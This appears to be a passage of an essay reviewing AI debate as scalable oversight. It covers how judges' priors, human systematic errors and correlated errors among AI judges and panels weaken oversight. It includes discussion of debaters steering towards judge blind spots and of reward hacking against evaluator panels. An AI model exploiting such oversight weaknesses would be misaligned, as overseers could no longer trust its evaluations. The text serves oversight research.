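Disagreement resolution improved on standard debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points. The largest gain was 27.5 points, from 46.8% to 74.3%, for Gemma judging GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on science questions. Disagreement resolution did better in ten of the twelve combinations of judge, models and question set, and the difference was statistically clear in eight.

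Standard debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two models was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution scored only 5.1 points higher than having the judge read both models' separate cases. Always accepting the stronger model's answer would have done slightly better than any of the protocols.

The judge in Jiang and colleagues' study verified very little, although they describe it as a verifier of the models' agreement. The models agreed in all but about a dozen cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost never corrected them. With stronger judges, standard debate did about three points better.

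The experiment is therefore evidence that capable models can often settle a disagreement correctly between themselves. It provides little evidence about whether reducing a dispute to one point helps a judge check that point. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to be truthful, but debate was meant for models that might not be.

### Agreement with people is not the same as truth

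The theorems about doubly-efficient debate and its successors guarantee that the verdict matches what the human-judgement oracle would support, but not that the oracle is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that such proofs treat people's judgements as defining what is correct.

Suppose that 80% of people, shown a record for Margaret and a record for Peggy, would say they are different women. Alice knows that Peggy is a nickname for Margaret and that the addresses match. She passes any check if she reports that 80% of people would say "different", but if she reports 5% because she knows the truth, Bob can stop the debate and win. Asking more people would only make the 80% estimate more precise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions.

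People can make such mistakes on the questions that debate is supposed to settle. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

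*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute co-written by Geoffrey Irving, suggests a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark any questions he likes, up to that share, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, he can replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives whatever errors Bob chooses. She needs several separate lines of support, because if her whole case rested on one leaf claim, Bob would mark it and she would lose.

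The remedy depends on what "all questions" means. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters can learn to steer towards unusual ones, and nearly every debate might then end on a question that people get wrong. Developers can record the questions that debates end on, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

Bob's list of marked questions would also be far too long to write down. UK AISI proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and using it to decide whether to reject each question as it comes up. Developers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out much of the debate in advance, and the post doesn't settle on a way to avoid this.

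A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. One suggestion in reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers to compare with. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The respondent conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets the allowance for human error by how high ε can go before useful work stalls, which could be well below the rate at which people are actually wrong.

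The same reader raised a more serious objection, using the question of whether a particular computer program will ever stop. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark every one of them. Similarly, questions about one survey log are far less than 1% of everything people might be asked, so Bob could overrule every judgement that favoured Alice. The objection assumes that Bob chooses his marks after hearing the question, as he does in the version with the saved copy.

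If only questions about the 212 deleted records counted, an ε of 1% would limit Bob to two of them. But developers would then need to know that people are wrong about no more than two of these records, and one widespread belief about nicknames could make people wrong about thirty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this kind of problem as a reason debate may fail on fuzzy tasks, since debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Thirty judgements that all depend on the same belief about nicknames would look like thirty separate reasons to rule for Bob.

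## What the judge believed before the debate

A judge who doesn't know that Peggy is short for Margaret will misread some of the deleted records, and neither debater will have caused the mistake.

A judge's prior assessment is what the judge believes, and how strongly, before reading the debate. It can keep the judge from accepting a persuasive argument, whether the argument's conclusion is true or false.

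### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how someone who knows little about a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. This novice either has no opinions on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them. A juror listening to two eyewitnesses is in a similar position. She did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

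Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have:

- the arguments the two experts give
- the agreement of other experts with one side
- the opinions of people qualified to assess the experts, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Most of these cannot help a judge choose between Alice and Bob, who are usually copies of one model with the same training and track record. Their interests are also equal and opposite. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can use a difference like that when only one side has a stake. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, and a debate judge is always in that situation.

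Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people cannot now check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Developers could likewise test models on questions whose answers become clear later. The results would show how far to trust debates between copies of a model, but not which copy is right in a particular debate.

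The judge could ask ten more copies for their opinion, but Goldman shows that this may add no evidence. Suppose a second expert is just as likely to share the first one's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time. Agreement supports the opinion only if it is more likely when the opinion is true than when it is false. The second expert could meet this condition by running a separate experiment or by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws.

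Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, followers who chose their leader carefully might give an outsider some evidence that the leader is reliable. Coady offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts, but he also sees some truth in Goldman's principle, which he explains through information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and each sensibly follows those before, so widespread agreement may rest on what the first few knew. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, holds that if an observer could be certain in advance that several thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one thinker's belief. Ten copies of one model reading the same log nearly meet this condition, so Coady's defence of siding with the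 larger number would probably not help the judge much.

The remaining evidence is the arguments themselves. Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can check from those that a novice can check too. When the important premises are ones only experts can check, a novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and infer that the one who does knows more. He calls this evidence inconclusive and warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that the speaker is a practised debater. AI debaters get this kind of practice when they are trained on verdicts.

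*No Trespassing!* describes two ways to decide whom to believe: assess the issue oneself, or assess the people testifying. It presents the first as extremely unpromising for a novice, because the experts know so much more. Debate is meant to make the first way possible by narrowing the dispute to something the judge can assess. But to compare two given names, the judge must know before the debate which names are short for which.

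### Why experimenters want judges who do not know the answer

A developer using debate would want a judge who knows about surveys, nicknames and statistics, but experimenters usually want one who does not know the answer. If judges are right 90% of the time after a debate, they may have been right just as often before it, in which case the debate contributed nothing to their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues dealt with judges' prior beliefs by hiding the story from them. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a separate condition where the judge answered alone. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. This lets them distinguish a debate that corrected 20 judges and misled none from one that corrected 40 and misled 20, even though accuracy would rise equally in both.

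An experimenter wants to know how much the debate changed the judge's accuracy, while a developer cares more about how often the final verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of one AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose by only three percentage points but reached 96%, while human judges' accuracy rose by 16 points to 58%. A developer would choose Gemini for those questions, even though debate helped it less. But debate is meant for questions that no available judge can answer alone, and experimenters use uninformed judges to try to imitate that situation.

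### Unfamiliar questions

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government supported research into such flights but concluded they were not viable.

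Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers used the answers to balance the numbers of participants who were right and wrong about the general claim. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Afterwards, some read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no access to the participant's beliefs. Others questioned a single copy in a consultancy. The experiments included 507 people, and the researchers also collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI models.

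Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 in consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. Getting 53 of 92 answers right is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with a wrong general belief and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. Those people improved from 20% to 44% but were still wrong more often than right.

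In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first subtopic before the debate and 58.4% on the second afterwards. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, but the result did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction). They also note that accuracy was nearly the same as after debates on the original question. The uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so transfer is possible but unproven.

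#### Groups of judges

Weighted voting produced the highest human accuracy. After the fact, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the votes of more confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72.

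Majority voting magnifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If three people's errors are independent, their majority is right 43% of the time when each person is right 45% of the time, and 65% of the time when each is right 60% of the time. The vote therefore added to the improvement the debate had already made in individual accuracy.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve participants' accuracy. In groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by five points. Participants who deliberated with two AI models improved by about three points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

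Increasing panels of AI judges from three members to seven brought no reliable gain. Requiring copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven that mixed several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after deliberating, but their members also had different demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the gain.

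#### AI judges with and without an assigned belief

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this was not statistically significant (p = .068), and it fell by about as much after a consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, in large part because of the order of the speeches. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second.

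The models probably knew many of the answers from training. To study how they correct mistakes, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a right or wrong general belief. When assigned a wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model reconciled those instructions as much as how it corrects mistakes.

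Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This fits the earlier experiments in which debate greatly helped AI judges when the stories were hidden from them.

### Contested questions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges recorded an answer and their confidence, took part in a debate or consultancy, and answered again. GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and the judges could question it.

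The table compares the two studies. For Carro and colleagues, it gives the results of people who answered the same question twice.

| Study and judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, right general belief | Debate | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Carro and colleagues, wrong general belief | Debate | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, right general belief | Consultancy | 60.4% | 58.3% |
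| Carro and colleagues, wrong general belief | Consultancy | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. Debate improved the accuracy of both groups by about seven points. The difference was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate.

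The mainstream and sceptical judges also began with nearly the same accuracy, so a general view of the pandemic evidently did little to help people judge a particular claim. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still be wrong about whether homemade cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones. The general beliefs tested in Carro and colleagues' study were weaker than the judges' strong opinions about the pandemic, but they often led directly to the wrong specific answer.

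A judge who firmly believes a false answer to the question itself is the harder case. Rahman and colleagues' study provides some evidence of this. Judges who began with a wrong answer and a confidence of 40 or less switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for those with a confidence above 70.

Recording the right answer in advance did little to protect judges from a lone persuader, and hearing an opponent protected them more. When a consultant argued for a false answer, judges who had begun with the right one gave it up 51% of the time. In debates, where one side always defended the truth, judges gave up right answers 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their initial confidence.

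The designs also differ in how many debates each person judged. In Carro and colleagues' study, each person judged only one, so nothing could carry over from one debate to the next. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed almost nine on average, which provides more data from fewer people. Both studies found a benefit for human judges, which is fairly good evidence that debate can move people away from a wrong belief, at least when they don't hold it very firmly.

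### Counting the prior once

The debate should change the judge's prior assessment only to the extent that it adds something new. The judge multiplies the prior odds by likelihood ratios and uses each piece of evidence only once, as with repeated citations.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether the deleted record in row 57 was a duplicate. The judge knows from other surveys that two records with the same surname and year of birth belong to the same person about one time in three, so the odds of a duplicate are 1 to 2. The judge then reads line 640 of the log, where the automatic comparison gives "same person". As before, the comparison is right with probability 0.8, so its result multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now 2 to 1, and the judge writes down 67%.

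In the debate, Alice cites line 640. The judge has already used it, so the odds that the record was a duplicate stay at 2 to 1. Bob then produces the original survey file, in which the identity numbers differ. If the file is also right with probability 0.8 and its errors are unrelated to those of the comparison, this evidence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter. The odds fall to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that the record was a duplicate, so the judge should rule for Bob.

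If the judge counts line 640 again when Alice cites it, the odds in her favor rise from 2 to 1 up to 8 to 1. Bob's file brings them back only to 2 to 1, and the judge rules for Alice. Nobody has said anything false, and the judge has weighed Bob's evidence properly, but the verdict is wrong on the available evidence because the judge counted line 640 twice.

General knowledge can count twice in the same way. If Bob argues that strangers often share a surname and year of birth, the starting figure of one in three already reflects that. But if the judge had never considered it and had started from a higher figure, Bob's argument should lower the odds. The judge therefore needs to record the reasons for the 67% as well as the number, or nobody can tell later which arguments it includes.

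Goldman's argument about the second expert also applies to the judge's own opinion. If the judge and Alice both believe the records were duplicates only because the agent described them that way in a comment, Alice's agreement with the judge adds no evidence that they were.

A judge also counts a prior twice by letting it determine how they read the evidence. A judge who leans towards Alice might accept her sources at a glance and look for faults only in Bob's. Carro and colleagues use the term "confirmation bias" for the general tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Dismissing Bob as careless because he disagrees is another form of the same mistake, and Christensen's Independence principle forbids it. Some of the judge's doubts about a surprising source may be justified, but the judge should account for them and the prior in a single calculation, as in the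 earlier example of the comparison that might be broken.

### Writing the answer down first

An answer recorded before the debate shows what the judge thought without the debaters' influence, but not why the judge thought so or whether the judge shares the debaters' mistakes. It may not even reflect a belief. When participants had to choose between two unfamiliar statements, their average confidence was about 58 out of 100, and some were probably guessing.

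People who guess may guess differently the second time, and neither study included judges who answered twice without hearing any arguments. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, 54 people started wrong and 38 started right. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, there would have been about 1.4 switches to the right answer for every switch away from it. Instead, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away, a ratio of nearly five to one, so guessing is unlikely to explain the gain. In the consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away, which is much closer to random switching.

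Recording an answer before the debate could also affect the verdict. Judges might keep their first answer to appear consistent, or adjust too little from their first confidence rating, which psychologists call anchoring. Every judge in both studies recorded an answer first, so neither study can show how large these effects are.

Recording an answer did not prevent people from changing their minds. In Carro and colleagues' study, a quarter of judges switched in debates and more than 40% in consultancies. Perhaps more would have switched if they had written nothing down, in which case both studies underestimate how much debate can correct people and how easily a consultant can mislead them. Confident judges switched less often, but this does not show that recording an answer discouraged switching, because people who are sure of an answer might resist changing it whether or not they have written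 it down.

To test whether recording an answer before the debate makes judges more stubborn, researchers could ask a random half of them to do so and compare the two halves' final verdicts. If it does, developers could ask one person for the prior assessment and another for the verdict. That would remove the pressure to be consistent, but it wouldn't show whether a particular judge had changed their mind. With an AI judge, they could ask two copies the question and show the debate to only one.

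Until someone runs that experiment, having Alice and Bob's judge write down an answer first seems worth the risk. The judge should also note how confident they are, which lines of the log they have already read and any outside knowledge they used. If the judge later moves from 67% to 33%, readers can use the note to check whether the change came from Bob's file or from hearing again about evidence the judge had already seen.

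## When the judge is an AI or relies on one

Writing down an answer first does not protect an AI judge from mistakes it shares with Alice and Bob from the start. A human judge has a similar problem if she asks an AI assistant to tell her what matters in the log.

Two models can share mistakes without communicating. They may have learned from the same text, such as web pages with the false claim that the averaging function in the agent's code skips blank entries. They may share an origin, because developers often build several models from one base model or train a small model to imitate a large one. The same supervisor may also have corrected both models and overlooked the same errors in each.

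Outsiders cannot always see these connections. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

### What an assistant adds

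Suppose a judge and her assistant each examine 1,000 flawed analyses, and each misses the flaw in 200. If their misses are independent, the assistant also misses 20% of the 200 flaws that the judge missed, so 40 get past both of them. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses alone. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4, this is 0.04 + 0.064, or 10.4%, and 104 flaws get through.

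Of the 200 flaws the judge missed, an independent assistant would have caught 160, but this one catches only 96. A correlation of 0.4 therefore reduces the assistant's help by 40%. The fraction of help lost equals the correlation whenever the judge and assistant miss flaws equally often. Testing the assistant alone would not reveal this loss, because it still catches 80% of all flaws.

Bob is a third checker, since his job is to find flaws in Alice's work. If he also missed 20% of flaws and all three checkers were independent, all three would miss only 8 flaws in 1,000. How often they all fail together depends on more than the correlation between each pair. In one simple case, they all succeed or all fail together on 40% of the analyses and are independent on the rest. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.4, and all three miss 85 flaws in 1,000.

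These figures apply when the judge looks for flaws herself and acts on any that she or the assistant finds. If she reads the assistant's report first and stops looking, as some AI judges did after a critic had given its view, together they miss about as many flaws as the assistant does alone.

What the judge asks an assistant to do also matters. The assistant can list every line of the log that mentions the 212 records, or rerun the analysis with those records restored, and she can check the result. But if she asks whether the deletions were reasonable, she gets the opinion of a model that may share Alice's beliefs.

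### One round of recursive oversight

In recursive oversight, a shared mistake can pass from an approved model to the next one it helps to supervise.

Suppose a statistician tests a model on 1,000 questions about data analysis. It answers 800 correctly, and she approves it as an assistant. Her colleagues then train a stronger model that answers 900 of the same questions correctly, and they use the assistant to grade its answers. There are 60 questions that both models get wrong, and on 50 of those they give the same wrong answer.

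If the assistant grades by comparing each answer with its own, it accepts the 760 answers that both models got right and the 50 mistakes they share. It also rejects 140 right answers to questions it got wrong itself, so the new model's reported accuracy is 81% instead of 90%. Training on these grades would reward the 50 shared mistakes and discourage the 140 right answers. If the developers then approve the new model to grade a third one, the shared mistakes can spread again.

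Kim and colleagues found errors of this kind when they used one real model's answers to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. Some graders overrated models from their own company by a large margin.

A debate could save many of the 140 right answers, because Alice can defend them with evidence that the assistant can check. It is less likely to correct the 50 shared mistakes. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) builds a formal framework from the idea that the side in the right will generally have access to more and better arguments. But if Bob is a copy of Alice and shares her belief about blank entries, he might not know the argument that would disprove it, even if the rules required him to argue the opposite. A weaker opponent who knew how the function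 worked could be more useful.

### How similar the mistakes are

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers have to subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. If the judge and her assistant are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, they agree in 80.8%. That is 12.8 points above chance out of a possible 32, or 0.4.

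*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the probability each model gives to each option. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this remained true after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had answered 51% of a multiple-choice version of the questions correctly and the small Qwen model only 41%. The bias also extended to similar models from other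 developers, so a judge from a different company is not necessarily neutral.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among 71 models. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

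This trend is a problem for AI judging, because developers will rely on AI judges most when models are too capable for people to find their mistakes. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. Both studies also use models that newer ones have surpassed, so the trend may have changed.

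In another experiment, which resembles a round of recursive oversight, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models improved by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and improved more on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the weaker model's. A supervisor seems to teach a model more when it has knowledge the model lacks. The researchers caution that they have found only a correlation. To show that similarity causes these effects, they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse.

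### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer who worries about one judge's blind spots might use several judges and take a vote. The variance formula from *SLMJury* shows how much this helps. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth as many independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes if ρ = 0 | Effective votes if ρ = 0.2 | Effective votes if ρ = 0.4 |
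|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

However many judges join, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 when the correlation is 0.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

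The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94% on the main test. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

The panel's unanimous verdicts are the most worrying. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, Kohli would have expected about 0.02% to be wrong.

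Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the better judges barely helped. Kohli tried several ways of combining the votes, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers where the better one was fixed in advance, without a vote, and found that the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. This addresses the objection that the models may have been right in some cases where most people were wrong. In all of these tests, the judges chose between two or three options. Judging a long debate about a log is a different task, and the correlation could be higher or lower.

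### Jurors who read the same evidence

Judges who have nothing in common can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same evidence. The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each juror is right more than half the time and they vote independently, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found the independence assumption unrealistic. Jurors in a courtroom see a shared body of evidence rather than the crime itself, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence.

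Line 640 of the log, for example, gives the result of an automatic comparison that is right 80% of the time. If the line is badly formatted and each juror independently has a 10% chance of misreading it, a single juror who relies on it will be right about the deleted record 74% of the time.

Nine independent jurors of that accuracy would reach the right majority verdict 94% of the time, but nine who all read line 640 would do so only 80% of the time, and a thousand would do no better. Extra jurors, like repeated citations, remove doubt only about the line's content. Dietrich and List prove more generally that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a court requires 95% certainty to convict, there may be no jury large enough to provide it.

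*Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar theorem about anything voters have in common, such as training, methods or blind spots. The majority of a very large panel is wrong whenever the shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

The remedy depends on what the judges share. If they all rely on line 640, they need another source, such as the original survey file, and new judges will not help. If they share a false belief from training, they would probably misread new evidence too, so the panel needs members who learned about the subject in some other way.

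#### The case for a mixed jury

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debate is especially vulnerable when a judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people oversee a debate. He expects juries to help when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but warns that voting can amplify a bias the jurors share.

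If 80% of people take Margaret and Peggy for different women, as in the earlier example, a randomly chosen jury of three deciding by majority vote gets this wrong about 90% of the time, and a jury of nine gets it wrong 98% of the time. One juror might know that Peggy is a nickname for Margaret, but she has only one of the nine votes.

She could explain this to the others if the jury talked first. But discussion can also make jurors less independent. In Carro and colleagues' AI panels, when all the members were copies of one model, those in the minority changed their answers much more often than those in the majority. *SLMJury* found that panels of small models that discussed an answer never did better than their strongest member. A jury could record each member's vote and reasons before discussion, so that the aunt is mentioned and any later change of mind is visible.

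A developer should not select jurors for their tendency to agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that as a panel of independent jurors grows, some disagreement becomes almost inevitable, even when the majority is very likely to be right. Nine independent jurors who are each right 74% of the time would be unanimous on only about 7% of yes-or-no questions. If a panel nearly always agrees on hard questions, its jurors may be excellent, or they may make the same mistakes.

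### Training against a panel

A shared mistake does more harm when a panel's scores are used to train a model, because training pushes the model toward whatever the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study a simple version of this effect. A model writes K answers to a question, several judges score each one, and the answer with the highest average score wins. An answer can win partly because the judges overrated it, so the winning score tends to exceed the answer's true quality.

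Suppose that a single judge's errors typically have size σ, that very large errors are rare, and that the panel is worth m effective votes. Afrin and Shihab's result then limits the average excess to

σ × √(2 ln K / m)

With 100 answers and one judge, the limit is about 3.0σ. A hundred independent judges would lower it to 0.3σ. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the hundred are equivalent to only 2.5 independent judges, and the limit is 1.9σ. Adding more judges with the same correlation soon stops lowering the limit. Searching through more answers keeps raising it, though slowly, with an increase of 41% from 100 answers to 10,000.

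Their second result is simpler and probably more important for debate. The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges make. If every judge overrates Alice's analysis by two points, the scores look the same as if the analysis were two points better. Measuring how much the judges disagree does not help, because a shared error produces no disagreement. Detecting the error requires comparing the scores with a measurement from outside the panel.

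Another AI model may not be a good enough outside reference. Afrin and Shihab tried two models from different families, and their rankings of answers had a moderate correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. A developer who used only one of them could not have told whether a difference between the panel and the reference came from the panel's errors or the reference's.

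Panels still helped somewhat in their experiments. When choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, a panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overstated the quality of its choice by less. No method of weighting the judges clearly picked better answers than a plain average. The test used only 120 problems and a model that solved just 3% of them, so the exact gain means little.

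### Several rounds in a row

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies nested scalable oversight, in which developers repeat the process so that each approved model oversees a stronger one. In the paper's calculation, every round has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three rounds has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 73%. Using more rounds makes each one easier, because the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees is smaller, but it also adds more rounds that could fail.

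Researchers paired AI judges and debaters of many strengths to estimate how likely debate is to work. On their main set of questions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning. This is encouraging because it suggests that a capable judge can decide well even when the debaters are very persuasive. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions but not on a fourth.

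Engels and colleagues' estimate for the whole process is much less encouraging. They considered a final model rated 400 points above the first judge on a chess-style scale, where a gap that size means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven. They put debate's chance of success at 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who chose sides at random.

That figure comes from extending fitted lines, since the researchers ran single debates and never trained one model under another's supervision. They acknowledge that real rounds may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink. The belief about blank entries, for example, could persist through every round. The first assistant passes its tests despite this belief and teaches it to the next model, so each later judge is less likely to notice it.

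### Which remedies have evidence behind them

There is only weak evidence for the most obvious remedy, which is to choose judges from different model families. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.93 independent votes, because those models tended to fail on the same hard items.

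Kim and colleagues found that models were more likely to share mistakes if they had the same developer or architecture. In their larger set of 349 models, each of these added about seven percentage points to the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer. It therefore makes sense to avoid a judge from the debaters' own model family, but a developer should measure how correlated the models' mistakes are instead of inferring it from brand names.

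Human judges seem to be more independent of one another. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same language tests. That estimate is probably too high, because the majority human answer counted as correct, even if most people had misread the sentence. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better. The most useful person on such a panel would notice what the models miss, but an average over people alone cannot show how common such people are.

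Human spot checks can still find errors that a panel shares, provided that they include cases where the AI judges agree. Sending people only the cases where the judges disagree would have missed all 29 unanimous mistakes in Kohli's main test. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, checking 30 of them at random would give about a 94% chance of finding at least one error. Human evaluators also have biases, as Recchia and colleagues warn, so the checkers should work from the log and not from the panel's explanation.

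Calibration against known answers has the best support. Kim and colleagues recommend it for every combination of judge and model, since a judge that grades one model fairly may overrate another. Afrin and Shihab's proof shows why some outside measurement is necessary. Calibration also need not take many items, since Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes settled after about 200.

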